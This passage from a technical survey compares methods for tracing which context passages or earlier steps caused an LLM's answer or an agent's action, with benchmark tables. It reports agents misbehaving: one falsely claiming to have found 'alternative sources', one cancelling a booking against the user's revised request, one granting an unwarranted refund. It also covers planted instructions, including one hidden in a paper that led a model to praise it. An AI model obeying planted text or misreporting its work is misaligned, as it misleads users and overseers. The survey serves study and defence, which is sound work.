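| MuSiQue | 0.06 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 21.7 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.05 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 44.0 |
| QMSum | 0.08 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 19.4 |
| Natural Questions | 0.11 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.96 | 8.5 |
| HotpotQA | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 8.1 |
| MS MARCO | 0.13 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.89 | 5.8 |

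AttnTrace matched or beat TracLLM's precision on all six datasets and was about 15 to 20 times faster. When two texts worked only together, it still found at least 98 per cent of them. AT2 did better than averaged attention at finding planted instructions (the first three rows) but worse at finding false facts (the last three). Wang and colleagues suggest that the important heads may vary with the task. This conflicts with the finding that coefficients from general training carry over, but that finding came from ordinary questions and summaries, not attacks.

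Reading attention requires access to the model's internals, which companies do not provide for closed models such as GPT-5. Wang and colleagues instead had Llama 3.1 read the same context and answer. This method recovered 92 per cent of the planted instructions that had changed GPT-5's answers. In another case, GPT-4o-mini recommended accepting a scientific paper that contained a hidden instruction to praise it, and the passage with that instruction got the highest score. The method works when a text would influence both models, but it doesn't show which texts the closed model attended to.

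Results on real conversations are less favorable. On ConFETTI, AttnTrace found only 47 per cent of the turns where information had originally entered. It found more of these turns than averaged attention did, but was worse at identifying the turns that the answer immediately depended on. AttnTrace's use of random subsets may explain both results. When a subset leaves out the summary, the model has to attend to the tool result, even if it relied on the summary in the recorded run. Splitting the text into words helped AttnTrace but not averaged attention, and it made AttnTrace too slow for large-scale use.

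### Gradients and curvature

A gradient measures how the log-probability of the target changes when someone slightly alters a token's embedding, the vector that represents the token at the model's input. One forward and one backward pass give the gradients for all tokens at once. A common score, gradient times input, multiplies each gradient by the embedding itself:

score(j) = xⱼ · ∂f/∂xⱼ, where f = log p(y | C)

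This estimates the effect of shrinking the embedding to zero, assuming f changes at a constant rate along the way. Unlike an attention weight, the score can be negative.

The assumption fails when two turns state the same fact. Let a and b stand for how fully the tool result and the summary are present, from 0 to 1. Suppose the support for the answer is a + b − ab, so either turn alone gives full support. When both are fully present, the slopes with respect to a and b are 1 − b and 1 − a, which are both 0. Gradient times input therefore gives neither turn any credit, just as leave-one-out would.

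Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline x′, often a set of zero vectors, to the real input x:

score(j) = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ (x′ + u(x − x′)) du

In the example, the slope at step u of the path is 1 − u, which averages to one half, so each turn gets 0.5, the same as its Shapley value. In practice, the software has to approximate the integral with many gradient calculations. The intermediate points blend word vectors with zeros and match no actual text, and a different baseline gives different scores.

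Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, add the second derivative, or curvature. Suppose a single source contributes 1 − (1 − a)². At a = 1 the slope is zero, although removing the source would eliminate the whole contribution. The curvature is −2, and the second-order estimate of the change from a = 1 to a = 0 is ½ × (−2) × (−1)² = −1, which is correct. HETA scores token i as

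score(i) = Mᵢ (β Sᵢ + γ Iᵢ)

HETA doesn't replace removal, because one of its terms, Iᵢ, is a removal score that measures how much masking the token changes the model's prediction. Mᵢ is the token's share of the attention that reaches the target through all the layers, adjusted for the size of the vectors it carries. Sᵢ is an estimate of curvature. The weights β and γ are both 0.5 by default.

HETA also fails on the repeated 15 per cent. The expression a + b − ab curves only when a and b change together. HETA's estimator measures how each token's embedding interacts with itself, and its masking term hides one token at a time, so the curvature and masking terms would both be zero for both turns.

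Pramanik and colleagues tested the scores by replacing individual tokens' contributions to the target position with values from another run. On GPT-J, an older model with six billion parameters, HETA's ranking had a correlation of 0.78 with the resulting drops in log-probability, compared with 0.49 for attention combined across layers and 0.41 for simple gradients. The differences were smaller in a deletion test, where HETA scored 0.60, ContextCite 0.54 and integrated gradients 0.52. The texts were short stories, biographies and passages with distracting sentences, not conversations with tools.

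HETA took 455 seconds to process 1,000 examples of 1,024 tokens each on GPT-J, in batches of eight, and used up to 53.2 GB of GPU memory. A lighter version took 245 seconds and used up to 31.7 GB. At 2,048 tokens per example, the full method took 1,280 seconds, nearly three times as long for twice the text. TauBench, a set of simulated airline and retail support conversations, averages about 7,000 tokens per conversation. If the time keeps growing at that rate, HETA would take about eight seconds per target token on a conversation of that length. The time also rises with the length of the target, so a 20-token sentence would take nearly three minutes. A single 7,000-token conversation would probably need more memory than a batch of eight 1,024-token examples, because it has almost as many tokens and the attention tables grow with the square of the length.

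Even that may be optimistic. Pramanik and colleagues report the same 455 seconds for 512 tokens, which is hard to reconcile with an algorithm that masks every token in turn. At the GPU's peak speed, one pass of a six-billion-parameter model over 1,024 tokens takes about 0.04 seconds. The reported 0.455 seconds per example is enough for about a dozen passes, but masking every token would take about a thousand.

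The version that uses less compute splits the text into overlapping 512-token windows, which Pramanik and colleagues acknowledge can miss interactions between distant passages. For example, it could miss that a refund depends on both a policy near the start of a long transcript and a remark near the end.

### Matching texts without reading the model

Text similarity is the only one of these signals that works from the transcript alone. The simplest version uses a small embedding model to convert the target and each earlier sentence to vectors. Texts with similar meanings should get similar vectors, so the method ranks the sentences by the cosine of the angle between each sentence's vector and the target's.

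Hou, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *LMLineage*, built a system that does this while an agent runs, without slowing it down. A retrieved web page is mostly menus and unrelated text, so comparing a sentence with the whole page hides the relevant part. LMLineage first looks for the best stretch of words, or window w, in each document. For an output sentence s, it maximises

score(w) = [ (1 / |s|) Σ_{t ∈ s} max_{u ∈ w} cos(t, u) ] × √|w|

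The part in brackets pairs every word of the sentence with its closest match in the window and averages the similarities. The square root favors longer windows. LMLineage then compares the sentence as a whole with the best window from each document and picks the closest document. If the similarity is 0.72, it assigns 72 per cent of the sentence to that document and 28 per cent to the model's own knowledge. This split is questionable because a heavily reworded sentence has a lower similarity even if all its content came from the document.

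The labelled corpus has only 71 sentences, taken from answers to ten questions in Chinese, each accompanied by three web pages. Hou and colleagues had three other models answer the same questions. LMLineage correctly identified the type of source (the user's question, the web or the model's own knowledge) for 66 to 79 per cent of the sentences in those answers. Comparing each output sentence with every input sentence identified it correctly for only 41 to 57 per cent. A web page with thousands of sentences is much more likely to contain a close match by chance than a question of two or three sentences.

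Hou and colleagues also combined the ten cases into sessions of up to 40 turns. In these sessions, LMLineage took about one second per turn on a GPU and was 55 to 63 per cent accurate. Its speed depends heavily on the setting. The original cases took 12.3 seconds each, and a live installation without a GPU took a median of 8.7 seconds and a maximum of 168. Another 90 turns from new conversations had no labels, so Hou and colleagues used them only to test speed and practicality.

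Similarity measures whether two texts resemble each other, which is closer to support than to influence. A document would get the same score if the model had never read it. The order number influenced the answer but has almost nothing in common with "68 dollars". The customer's question about the refund shares much of its wording with the answer but supplies neither number. LMLineage made this kind of mistake in seven of ten test sessions, where it attributed sentences to the user's question instead of the web page.

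### Comparing costs

Tang and colleagues ran five of these methods on ConFETTI, scoring the whole preceding transcript in one pass. The table gives the time per target and two measures of accuracy, both averaged over four models. The first is the share of original turns that each method found, and the second is the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) for the links between turns.

| Method | Seconds per target | Original turns found | F1 for links |
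|---|---|---|---|
| Text similarity | 0.04–0.05 | 58.5% | 26.7% |
| Averaged attention | 0.2 | 33.7% | 38.4% |
| AT2 | 0.2 | 39.1% | 40.2% |
| AttnTrace | 3 | 46.8% | 24.5% |
| ContextCite | 9.5 | 39.1% | 38.1% |

The conversations averaged about 2,100 tokens. On TauBench, where they averaged more than three times as many, ContextCite's time rose to 25.5 seconds. AT2 can be even faster than the table shows. If the software saves the model's internal vectors as the model writes the answer, computing the scores takes less than half the time of one forward pass. Tang and colleagues worked from finished transcripts, so they had to run the model again.

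ContextCite, a removal method, took almost 50 times as long as AT2 but found the same share of original turns and scored slightly lower on links. However, other language models produced the reference labels, so a removal method's results could differ from those labels and still correctly identify what caused the output.

Using attention or similarity to pick a shortlist, then removing only those sources, gives causal evidence with less computation. ContextCite's 64 runs took 9.5 seconds, or about 0.15 seconds each. At that rate, testing all 32 combinations of five shortlisted turns would take about five seconds and show whether any of them duplicate or depend on one another. But this method never tests sources left off the shortlist, and averaged attention missed about two-thirds of the original turns.

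## What if the source reached the answer through an earlier reply?

Averaged attention found only about a third of the original turns on ConFETTI, and ContextCite did little better. Both score the whole preceding transcript in a single pass, which Tang and colleagues call flat attribution. A flat method works well when the model takes a fact straight from its source, but it often misses the source when an earlier reply already contains the fact. Provenance collapse happens because the model has already absorbed the source's content into the earlier reply and doesn't attend to the source when it writes the answer. In the refund conversation, a flat method would give most of the score to the summary in turn 4 and little to the tool result in turn 3.

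Tang and colleagues' main example is a conversation with an airline's support agent. In turn 28, the agent tells a customer that "your travel insurance will provide a full refund". This claim rests on the agent's decision in turn 24 that the customer was eligible. That decision combined the health reason the customer gave in turn 23 with an insurance field in a record that a tool returned in turn 9. The agent had reached that record through lookups that started from the user ID in turn 3.

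Flat attribution gives its highest score to turn 27, which confirms the cancellation of the booking, and misses turns 23 and 3. A cancellation and a refund are closely related, but turn 27 contains nothing about insurance, so a reader who checked it could neither confirm nor reject the claim. This is a worse result than in the refund conversation, where stopping at turn 4 at least leads the reader to the right percentage.

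### Tracing one turn at a time

Tang and colleagues' remedy, Tokengeist, applies a flat method repeatedly. It explains the answer, then explains the replies that the answer depended on, and continues until it reaches text that came from outside the model. Any flat method can supply the scores. The steps are:

1. Score every sentence before the target span, and give each earlier turn the score of its best sentence.
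2. Keep the three turns with the highest scores.
3. If a turn came from the user or the system, record it as a source and stop there.
4. If a turn is a tool result, link it to the assistant turn that requested it and continue from that request.
5. If a turn came from the assistant, make the whole turn the new target and go back to step 1, using only the text before it.
6. Stop after eight links. Then, at each turn, discard every link that scored less than 0.85 of the strongest one.

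In the refund conversation, the first pass might pick turns 3, 4 and 5. Turn 5 is the customer's remark about the open box, so that branch of the trace ends there. Tracing the summary in turn 4 leads to the tool result in turn 3, which the software links to the request in turn 2. Tracing that request leads to the order number in turn 1. If the trace reaches turn 3 by two routes, the software adds a second link to the same turn.

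Step 4 needs no scoring because the model didn't write the tool result, so there are no attention weights to explain it. The rule is right about what triggered the result but leaves out everything else that shaped it, such as the contents of the shop's database.

The cut-off in step 6 is relative because attention scores are small, typically between 0.01 and 0.15, and vary from turn to turn. In a trial on held-out ConFETTI conversations, keeping three links per turn without the cut-off reduced the F1 score for links from 0.73 to 0.49 because it added many wrong links to the graph. With the cut-off, keeping only the strongest link per turn worked almost as well (F1 of 0.729) as keeping two or three (about 0.736).

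That is a weakness for answers that combine facts. If turn 4 scores 0.10 and turn 5 scores 0.08, the ratio is 0.8 and the software discards the link to "I opened the box", even though the deduction depends on it. Targets with several sources were the hardest. The recursive method averaged an F1 of 52 per cent on them, compared with about 70 per cent on targets that depend on a chain of turns. Flat attention scored only 23 per cent on the targets with several sources.

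A recursive trace never needs more scoring runs than there are turns, because the software explains each turn only once. This keeps real conversations far below the worst case, in which every turn leads to three more and the number of runs grows as 3 to the power of the depth, or 6,561 at depth eight. Traces also end at user messages, and the links from tool results to requests need no run. The graphs averaged about 7 turns on ConFETTI and 18 on TauBench. With averaged attention, a recursive trace took about 0.6 seconds per target on ConFETTI and 1.2 seconds on TauBench, while the flat method took 0.2 seconds on ConFETTI. ContextCite took 23 seconds on ConFETTI and 70 on TauBench, and up to 817 seconds for a single target.

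### What recursion adds

Tang and colleagues compared flat and recursive versions of the same methods on both datasets, using reference graphs that other language models had produced. The table gives averages over four open models, in per cent. The column "Flat with tool links" gives results for a flat method that also links tool results to their requests but doesn't explain earlier replies.

| Measure | Data | Method | Flat | Flat with tool links | Recursive |
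|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 for links | ConFETTI | Averaged attention | 38.4 | 56.7 | 70.3 |
| F1 for links | ConFETTI | AT2 | 40.2 | 58.5 | 72.4 |
| F1 for links | ConFETTI | AttnTrace | 24.5 | 34.2 | 42.5 |
| F1 for links | TauBench | Averaged attention | 18.8 | 30.4 | 52.5 |
| F1 for links | TauBench | AT2 | 18.1 | 28.7 | 54.5 |
| F1 for links | TauBench | AttnTrace | 11.8 | 14.6 | 20.8 |
| Original turns found | ConFETTI | Averaged attention | 33.7 | 52.0 | 91.9 |
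| Original turns found | ConFETTI | AT2 | 39.1 | 56.0 | 92.5 |
| Original turns found | ConFETTI | AttnTrace | 46.8 | 60.7 | 86.6 |
| Original turns found | TauBench | Averaged attention | 15.4 | 16.2 | 86.9 |
| Original turns found | TauBench | AT2 | 19.9 | 20.9 | 86.2 |
| Original turns found | TauBench | AttnTrace | 28.1 | 32.1 | 64.8 |

Recursion improved every method on both measures. The most striking result is the jump in original turns found, but that measure counts only turns where a chain ends, typically user messages. In the refund conversation, it would count the order number in turn 1 and the open box in turn 5, but not the policy in turn 3, because a tool result always comes from an earlier request. A customer disputing the refund most needs to see turn 3, which the F1 for links does include.

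A trace can also find more original turns just by listing more turns, so Tang and colleagues also report an F1 score for turns, which penalises wrong ones. With Llama 3.1 and averaged attention on TauBench, recursion raised this score from 24 to 68 per cent, so most of the gain in original turns found is real. With AttnTrace and the same model, recursion raised the share of original turns found from 36 to 77 per cent but the F1 score only from 22 to 31, so many of the turns it added must have been wrong.

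The tool links account for more than half of the improvement in F1 for links on ConFETTI and about a third on TauBench. This gain was close to guaranteed, because the labelling rules gave each tool result exactly one link, to the request that triggered it. Any flat method could easily add the same rule. But with the rule added, averaged attention found only 16.2 per cent of the original turns on TauBench, up from 15.4. Almost all of the rise to 86.9 per cent came from explaining the assistant's earlier replies.

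Text similarity is a second control, because it doesn't use the model's internals. Its recursive version found 81 per cent of the original turns on ConFETTI, up from 59, and 77 per cent on TauBench, up from 40. The F1 for links was only 37 and 15 per cent, respectively. Going back step by step apparently reaches the start of many chains even with crude scores, but identifying the turns in between correctly takes a better scoring method.

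Provenance collapse is not a quirk of attention weights, because it also occurs with ContextCite, a removal method. ContextCite found 39 per cent of the original turns on ConFETTI and 24 per cent on TauBench when applied flat, and 84 and 78 per cent when applied recursively. One would expect this gap because direct and total effects differ. A low flat score for the tool result may be a correct estimate of its direct effect, but it is a mistake to read it as the total effect.

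In the main tests, the scores came from a model that had not written the conversations. TauBench's assistant turns came from GPT-4.1, so the attention weights show how a smaller model processes GPT-4.1's text. Tang and colleagues also had Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 write the assistant turns themselves, and recursion helped just as consistently. On Llama's own ConFETTI conversations, recursion raised averaged attention's F1 for links from 52.5 to 83.0 per cent. These scores aren't directly comparable with those in the table, because the test included only targets whose whole chain the model had reproduced, and such chains tend to be short.

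Recursion also helps find where a mistake came from. In one ConFETTI conversation, a user asks in turn 0 to cancel a flight and a hotel, then says in turn 2 that the flight should stay. The agent cancels the flight anyway and reports success in turn 9. A trace of that report should lead to turn 0, the outdated request that the agent followed. On false statements like this one, the F1 for the source of the error was 0.16 with flat attention and 0.66 with recursion. Recursion did not help find the evidence for the correct answer, such as turn 2, and the F1 for that evidence stayed below 0.3. This is the right result, because turn 2 did not cause the report.

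### Adding up every route

Tokengeist returns a graph of turns but doesn't calculate a source's total influence on the answer. Other methods do this by adding up the influence along every path from the source to the answer. Researchers developed these methods mainly for reasoning models, which write long intermediate steps before they answer. As with the summary in turn 4, the model wrote these steps itself and later text depends on them.

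Suppose that 0.8 of the influence on the summary came from the tool result, and that 0.9 of the influence on the answer came from the summary and only 0.05 directly from the tool result. The tool result's indirect influence on the answer is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and adding the direct 0.05 makes its total 0.77. A flat method would give 0.05. If the rest of the influence on both the summary and the answer came from the customer's messages, their total is 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.23. The totals add up to 1, so this calculation traces the whole answer back to text from outside the model.

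With hundreds of sentences, nobody could list the routes one by one. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, do the sum with a matrix. Let Aᵢⱼ be the direct influence of piece j on piece i. The total influence is

T = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. The entries of A² cover routes with one stop on the way, those of A³ cover routes with two stops, and so on. The series ends by itself because later text can't influence earlier text. In the example, A contains 0.05 for the direct route and A² contains 0.72.

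Their method, CAGE, fills in the matrix by applying an ordinary attribution method to each generated sentence in turn. It then sets negative scores to zero and scales the influences on each sentence to add up to 1. Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with the usual practice of adding up only the prompt's direct influence. Their deletion tests removed the highest-scoring parts of the prompt first and tracked how quickly the recorded output became less probable. CAGE did better in all 80 comparisons in their main results, which covered five attribution methods. The average improvement was 16 per cent on maths word problems and 11 per cent on two other tasks.

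They also padded the maths problems with irrelevant sentences and checked whether the scores covered all the sentences needed to solve them. CAGE scored higher in 17 of 20 comparisons, with an average gain of 40 per cent. This measure counts a needed sentence as covered only if its share is between half and one and a half times an equal share. Adding up many routes tends to even out the scores, which may by itself account for some of the gain.

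#### FlashTrace

Explaining every generated token separately takes a long time when a model writes thousands of them. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, developed a faster method called FlashTrace. They started from a trial with Qwen3-8B, an open model. As the model's reasoning grew longer, its share of the total score rose from about 80 to over 90 per cent. The share of relevant input tokens that an existing method ranked in its top tenth fell from 26 per cent, when the model answered directly, to under 10 per cent. The trial used one example, but the pattern matches what Tang and colleagues found in conversations.

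FlashTrace saves time by treating a whole stretch of text as one target. The vector vⱼ that an attention head reads from token j is the same for every later token i, and only the weight αᵢⱼ differs. The contribution of token j to all the tokens in a stretch S is therefore

Σ_{i ∈ S} αᵢⱼ vⱼ = vⱼ × Σ_{i ∈ S} αᵢⱼ

The software adds up the weights, which are single numbers, and handles each long vector only once. It then scores token j by how much of the combined result at S would disappear without j's contribution.

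The first pass explains the answer and divides the score between the input and the reasoning. The next pass explains the reasoning, giving most weight to the tokens that scored highest in the first pass. The final score of an input token is

w = w₀ + ρ₀ w₁ + ρ₀ρ₁ w₂ + …

Here wₖ is the token's score in pass k, and ρₖ is the share that went to the reasoning in that pass. In the refund example, where the summary takes the place of the reasoning, w₀ is 0.05, ρ₀ is 0.9 and w₁ is 0.8, which again gives 0.77. Pan and colleagues normally run only one extra pass, so anything it assigns to even earlier reasoning is lost.

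FlashTrace did best on variable tracking, a task where the prompt contains assignments such as X₂ = X₁ scattered through unrelated text and the model has to follow the chain. It placed 51 to 76 per cent of the relevant tokens in the top tenth of its ranking, compared with 17 to 25 per cent for the best earlier method. On several simpler retrieval tasks, it performed about as well as information flow routes (IFR), the earlier method it builds on. For a target of 5,000 tokens, it took less than 20 seconds, while IFR took over 38 minutes.

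It is less clear that the extra pass is responsible for this result. Pan and colleagues varied the number of passes on MoreHopQA, a set of multi-step reasoning questions. On RISE, a deletion test in which lower is better, the score was 0.127 with no extra pass, 0.128 with one and 0.133 with three. A related measure, MAS, improved slightly from 0.209 to 0.205 with one extra pass, but was back at 0.209 with three. Pan and colleagues call the effect of the first extra pass a significant improvement, but the scores barely changed. The comparison did not cover variable tracking, where recursion should matter most.

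Another of their experiments gives stronger support for recursion. As a benchmark for FlashTrace, they built a slow version of IFR that traces every reasoning token separately. On MoreHopQA, this lowered IFR's RISE score (lower is better) from 0.146 to 0.116, compared with FlashTrace's 0.128. The slow version took 11.2 seconds per example instead of 0.72. Following the reasoning back therefore seems to help, but merging all of it into one weighted target may lose most of the benefit.

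#### VTRACE

*Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to models that read images as well as text. Its method, VTRACE, divides an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. In one example, the evidence for the answer is an officer's cap in a picture of 176 patches. The patch with the cap ranks 164th by direct influence, 51st by the single strongest route through the model's reasoning, and 2nd by the sum of all routes. The cap's influence was spread across many weak routes, through words such as "wearing" and "badge".

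VTRACE uses nearly the same sum as CAGE, but gives longer routes less weight:

R = γW + γ²W² + γ³W³ + … = (I − γW)⁻¹ − I

W contains the direct influences, scaled so that the largest is 1, and γ sets how much each additional step counts. In the refund example, the scaled influences are 0.89 from the tool result to the summary, 1 from the summary to the answer, and 0.056 from the tool result to the answer. The direct route accounts for 6 per cent of the tool result's total with γ = 1, and 38 per cent with γ = 0.1. Because this share depends on γ, the totals are useful for ranking sources but don't measure how much of a source's influence was indirect.

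Yuan and colleagues tested VTRACE on six sets of questions about images. They rescaled the scores for image patches and words to make them comparable, then ranked both together. Removing the top-ranked tokens lowered the probability of the recorded response faster than it did with earlier methods' rankings, improving the deletion score by 18.0 per cent on average. In the reverse test, which restores the top-ranked tokens first, the score improved by 7.1 per cent.

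Here, removing the indirect routes worsened the deletion score from 0.187 to 0.273 and the insertion score (where higher is better) from 0.610 to 0.470. No other part of the method mattered nearly as much. VTRACE is also fast, because it builds the matrix once and can then explain any part of the response. Explaining every generated token took 0.26 seconds, compared with 0.24 for a single stretch. Yuan and colleagues did not test it on long agent runs, and their reasoning traces came from single questions rather than conversations.

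### Does influence carry through a chain?

All four methods assume that if a source influenced a reply and the reply influenced the answer, then the source influenced the answer. This assumption can fail when the source affected one part of the reply and the answer used a different part.

Suppose the operator's system message asks the assistant to be brief and friendly. This accounts for half of the influence on the summary in turn 4, all of it on the wording and none on the figures. The answer in turn 6 takes only the figures. Multiplying along the chain gives the system message 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 of the influence on "68 dollars". Its real influence by this route is zero. To get that result, one would have to keep the two parts of the summary separate:

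figures: 0 × 0.9 = 0

wording: 0.5 × 0 = 0

The error shrinks as the units get smaller. If each token in the summary has its own links, the token "15" can lead to the policy while the friendly words lead to the system message. Some error remains because the vector at "15" carries more than the number. It may also contain information about the reply's tone or language, and these methods don't separate this from the number.

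Tokengeist is the most exposed to this problem because it explains whole turns from the second step onward. If turn 4 had also given a delivery date from an earlier tool result, the trace could include that result as a source of the refund. Tang and colleagues leave tracing smaller pieces to future work. They point out that it isn't obvious what it means to explain a fragment of a reply that the model wrote all at once. The graphs would also become much larger, and the scores harder to compare.

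A chain can fail even when every link concerns the same fact. Suppose the tool result says that the customer bought the headphones 12 days ago, the summary repeats this, and the assistant concludes that the 30-day limit has not passed. Changing 12 to 11 in the tool result would change the summary but not the conclusion. Deleting the date from the summary might well change the conclusion. The two links involve different changes, so multiplying their strengths has no clear meaning.

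The sums also cannot show one route cancelling out another, because CAGE, FlashTrace and VTRACE all replace negative influences with zero. Walker and Ewetz explain that negative values make the totals unstable as they pass through the graph, and in their tests allowing them made the results worse. Without negative values, the total can never be smaller than the direct score. A real total effect can be smaller, for example when the assistant corrects a tool's wrong figure. Walker and Ewetz therefore describe their graph as an abstraction, not an account of the model's internal computation. Pan and colleagues say their scores measure how much information a token contributes, which is not the same as a direct causal effect.

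The tests used to evaluate these methods would mostly fail to detect the problem with wording. In the deletion tests for FlashTrace and VTRACE, the recorded output includes the reasoning as well as the answer. Removing an instruction to be friendly makes friendly reasoning less probable, even if the final figure is as probable as before, so a method scores better if it ranks that instruction highly. The reference graphs for Tokengeist may have a similar flaw, because the labelling instructions define a dependency as one turn being necessary for another and do not clearly limit it to the part of the turn that the answer used.

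*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids multiplying along chains by explaining the reasoning and the answer together. The method runs the model over the same recorded response twice, once with the original prompt and once with the source tokens masked. It then works backward through the network and divides the difference in log-probability among the source tokens. The scores can be negative and add up exactly to the measured difference.

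The approach works because the log-probability of a response is a sum. For a source s, intermediate text m and an answer y,

log p(m, y | s) = log p(m | s) + log p(y | s, m)

The tool result gets credit for the summary at the point where the model wrote it, so credit doesn't have to be passed along a chain. On retrieval tasks, DeltaTrace found between 6 and 24 percentage points more of the relevant text than FlashTrace did. Its deletion scores with Qwen3-8B were better on 10 of 13 tasks, including 0.070 against 0.128 on MoreHopQA. Part of the advantage on deletion scores comes from the method's design, because Liang and colleagues divide up almost the same quantity that the deletion test measures.

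However, DeltaTrace explains the whole response. The friendly system message rightly gets a high score because it shaped much of the text. If the target is only "68 dollars", the first term drops out. The summary is then fixed, and the tool result again gets credit only for its small direct effect.

When connecting a source with a figure, it is safer to trace only the words that state the figure. One can remove the 15 per cent clause from turn 3 and measure the probability of "15 per cent" in turn 4, then remove those words from turn 4 and measure the probability of "68 dollars". This keeps the friendly wording out of the calculation. The method is easy to apply to a percentage that the assistant copied, but much harder to apply to a decision like the one in turn 24 of the airline conversation, where the agent combined a health reason and an insurance record into a conclusion that neither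 contained.

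## Which earlier step led an agent to its action?

Agents make many decisions like the one in turn 24 of the airline conversation. The result is often an action, such as a cancelled booking or a bank transfer, with no wording to compare with a source. One way to explain an action is to go through the run in order and find the step at which the action became likely.

Qian and colleagues trace an agent's action to earlier steps in two stages. They first find the steps at which the recorded action became more probable, then score the sentences inside those steps.

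### Crediting each step with its gain

Let a be the recorded action and C₁, …, Cₙ the steps before it, each of which is one observation or one action of the agent. The software shows the model only the first i steps and records the log-probability of a as the next thing the agent does:

ψᵢ = log p(a | C₁, …, Cᵢ)

The score of step i is its gain, the change in this value when the step appears:

gᵢ = ψᵢ − ψᵢ₋₁

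A negative gain means the step made the action less likely. Nothing comes before the first step, so it has a gain only if someone also scores the action with an empty context.

When the gains are added together, all the values in the middle cancel:

g₂ + g₃ + … + gₙ = (ψ₂ − ψ₁) + (ψ₃ − ψ₂) + … + (ψₙ − ψₙ₋₁) = ψₙ − ψ₁

The gains therefore divide the total change exactly, as Shapley values do, but they use only the order in which the steps actually arrived.

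This can be an advantage when two turns contain the same fact, because the gain can identify a source that leave-one-out misses. In the earlier example of the repeated 15 per cent, the tool result came first and raised the probability of the answer from 0.10 to 0.88, a gain of log(0.88 / 0.10), or about 2.17. The summary then raised it only to 0.90, a gain of about 0.02.

When the answer needs two facts together, the one that arrives last gets nearly all the credit. The model can't work out "68 dollars" until it has both the policy and the fact that the box is open. The customer mentions the open box in turn 5, after the policy has arrived, so turn 5 would get most of the gain. If the customer had mentioned it in turn 1, most of the gain would go to the tool result in turn 3, even though the facts and the answer would be the same.

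The agent's own reasoning causes a more common problem. Suppose an agent looks up a flight, writes a thought about what to do and then cancels the booking:

| Text the model has seen | Log-probability of the cancellation | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The request | −12 | |
| The request and the tool result | −11 | 1 |
| The request, the tool result and the agent's thought | −2 | 9 |

The thought accounts for nine of the ten units. With natural logarithms, this means the thought made the cancellation about 8,100 times as likely, while the tool result made it only 2.7 times as likely. But the agent may have had that thought only because the tool result showed that the airline had withdrawn the flight.

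The gain misses this because it measures how likely the action is as the next move. After the tool result, the agent's next move was to write a thought. A step can make an action almost certain two moves later and still have a gain near zero. The gain is therefore not a total effect. It isn't a direct effect either, because it leaves out the later text instead of holding it fixed.

One remedy is to make the thought the new target and calculate the gains for it, as in recursive attribution. Another is to change the tool result and rerun the agent to see whether it still has the same thought. It also helps to choose the target carefully. In an example from *Causal Agent Replay*, an agent looks up an order, decides to refund it and then calls the refund tool. The call only carries out the agent's decision from the previous step, so the decision is the better target.

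### Necessary and sufficient sentences

A step with a high gain may be a long document, so the second stage looks for the sentences in it that mattered. Let C be the run up to and including that step. For each sentence s in the step, Qian and colleagues calculate two scores:

Drop(s) = log p(a | C) − log p(a | C without s)

Hold(s) = log p(a | s) − log p(a | C)

Drop measures how necessary the sentence is, and is the leave-one-out score within this shorter context. Hold measures how sufficient the sentence is by comparing the action's probability given that sentence alone with its probability given everything up to that point. The final score is the sum of Drop and Hold.

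Suppose the action has a log-probability of −2 given the full context, −7 without the sentence and −6 given only the sentence. Then Drop is 5, Hold is −4 and the sum is 1. The full-context term appears once with each sign, so it cancels:

Drop(s) + Hold(s) = log p(a | s) − log p(a | C without s)

The combined score compares how well the model predicts the action from the sentence alone with how well it predicts it from everything else. If two sentences state the same fact, removing either changes little, but the model may predict the action well from either one alone, so Hold can rank both above irrelevant text. However, the model has to predict a tool call from one isolated sentence, which is very unlike the context in a real run.

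Leaving the later steps out of C helps when the agent repeats a fact in its next thought, because the copy then can't hide the importance of the original.

### Eight test cases

In Qian and colleagues' delayed-shipment example, the agent gives an unwarranted refund even though nothing fails, so a search for errors would miss it. Their method is meant to trace the refund to the agent's memory of earlier refunds.

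The researchers tested eight runs, which do not include that example. They designed seven and took one from GAIA, a benchmark of questions for assistants. Three runs depend mainly on memory and five on tools. In four the agent behaves properly, and in the other four it does something undesirable without an obvious error. Llama 3.1 70B generated all the runs and supplied the probabilities, so the scores describe the model that acted.

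In one run, an agent acting as a family's financial adviser had instructions to be extremely frugal. The user reported ignoring its advice and buying an expensive gaming laptop, whose performance then helped them earn $800. When the user asked about a $1,000 office chair, the agent recommended it. The report about the laptop had the highest gain, and its top-ranked sentence was the one about the $800. The agent had apparently generalised from one good outcome to a different purchase.

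Another run shows how the method can expose a false explanation. A user asks for a training manual based on a report and describes the report's main findings. The agent's searches fail, but it claims to have found "alternative sources" and writes the manual. The user's request has the highest gain, which suggests that the agent based the manual on the user's description of the report.

The problem with the agent's own text also appears in these runs. In one, a user tells a fitness coach about a knee injury in step 3, and the coach changes the training plan in step 4. When the coach later recommends gentle exercises, step 4 gets the highest gain, although the information about the injury came from the user. In another, a user reports a rainstorm, and the step with the highest gain is the one where the agent updates its memory with the new weather.

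To test the second stage, Qian and colleagues had five people mark the sentences they thought had contributed to each action, and kept only the sentences that all five marked. The table shows how often each method ranked at least one of these sentences near the top.

| Method | Ranked first | In the top 3 | In the top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop plus Hold | 93.75% | 100% | 100% |
| Leave-one-out | 81.25% | 93.75% | 100% |
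| ContextCite | 81.25% | 93.75% | 93.75% |

These percentages are all multiples of one sixteenth, so the lead in the first column probably comes from two steps out of 16. A gradient method ran out of memory on the long cases. The comparison also took place within steps that the gain had already selected, so it doesn't show whether those were the right steps.

### Larger tests of the gain

Two later benchmarks tested that. In *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) labelled one primary cause in each of 1,351 agent runs. Language models drafted and checked the labels, and people reviewed them. The gain ranked the labelled cause first in 37 per cent of runs overall, but the results depended heavily on the kind of action.

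| Action to explain | Source of runs | Gain | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
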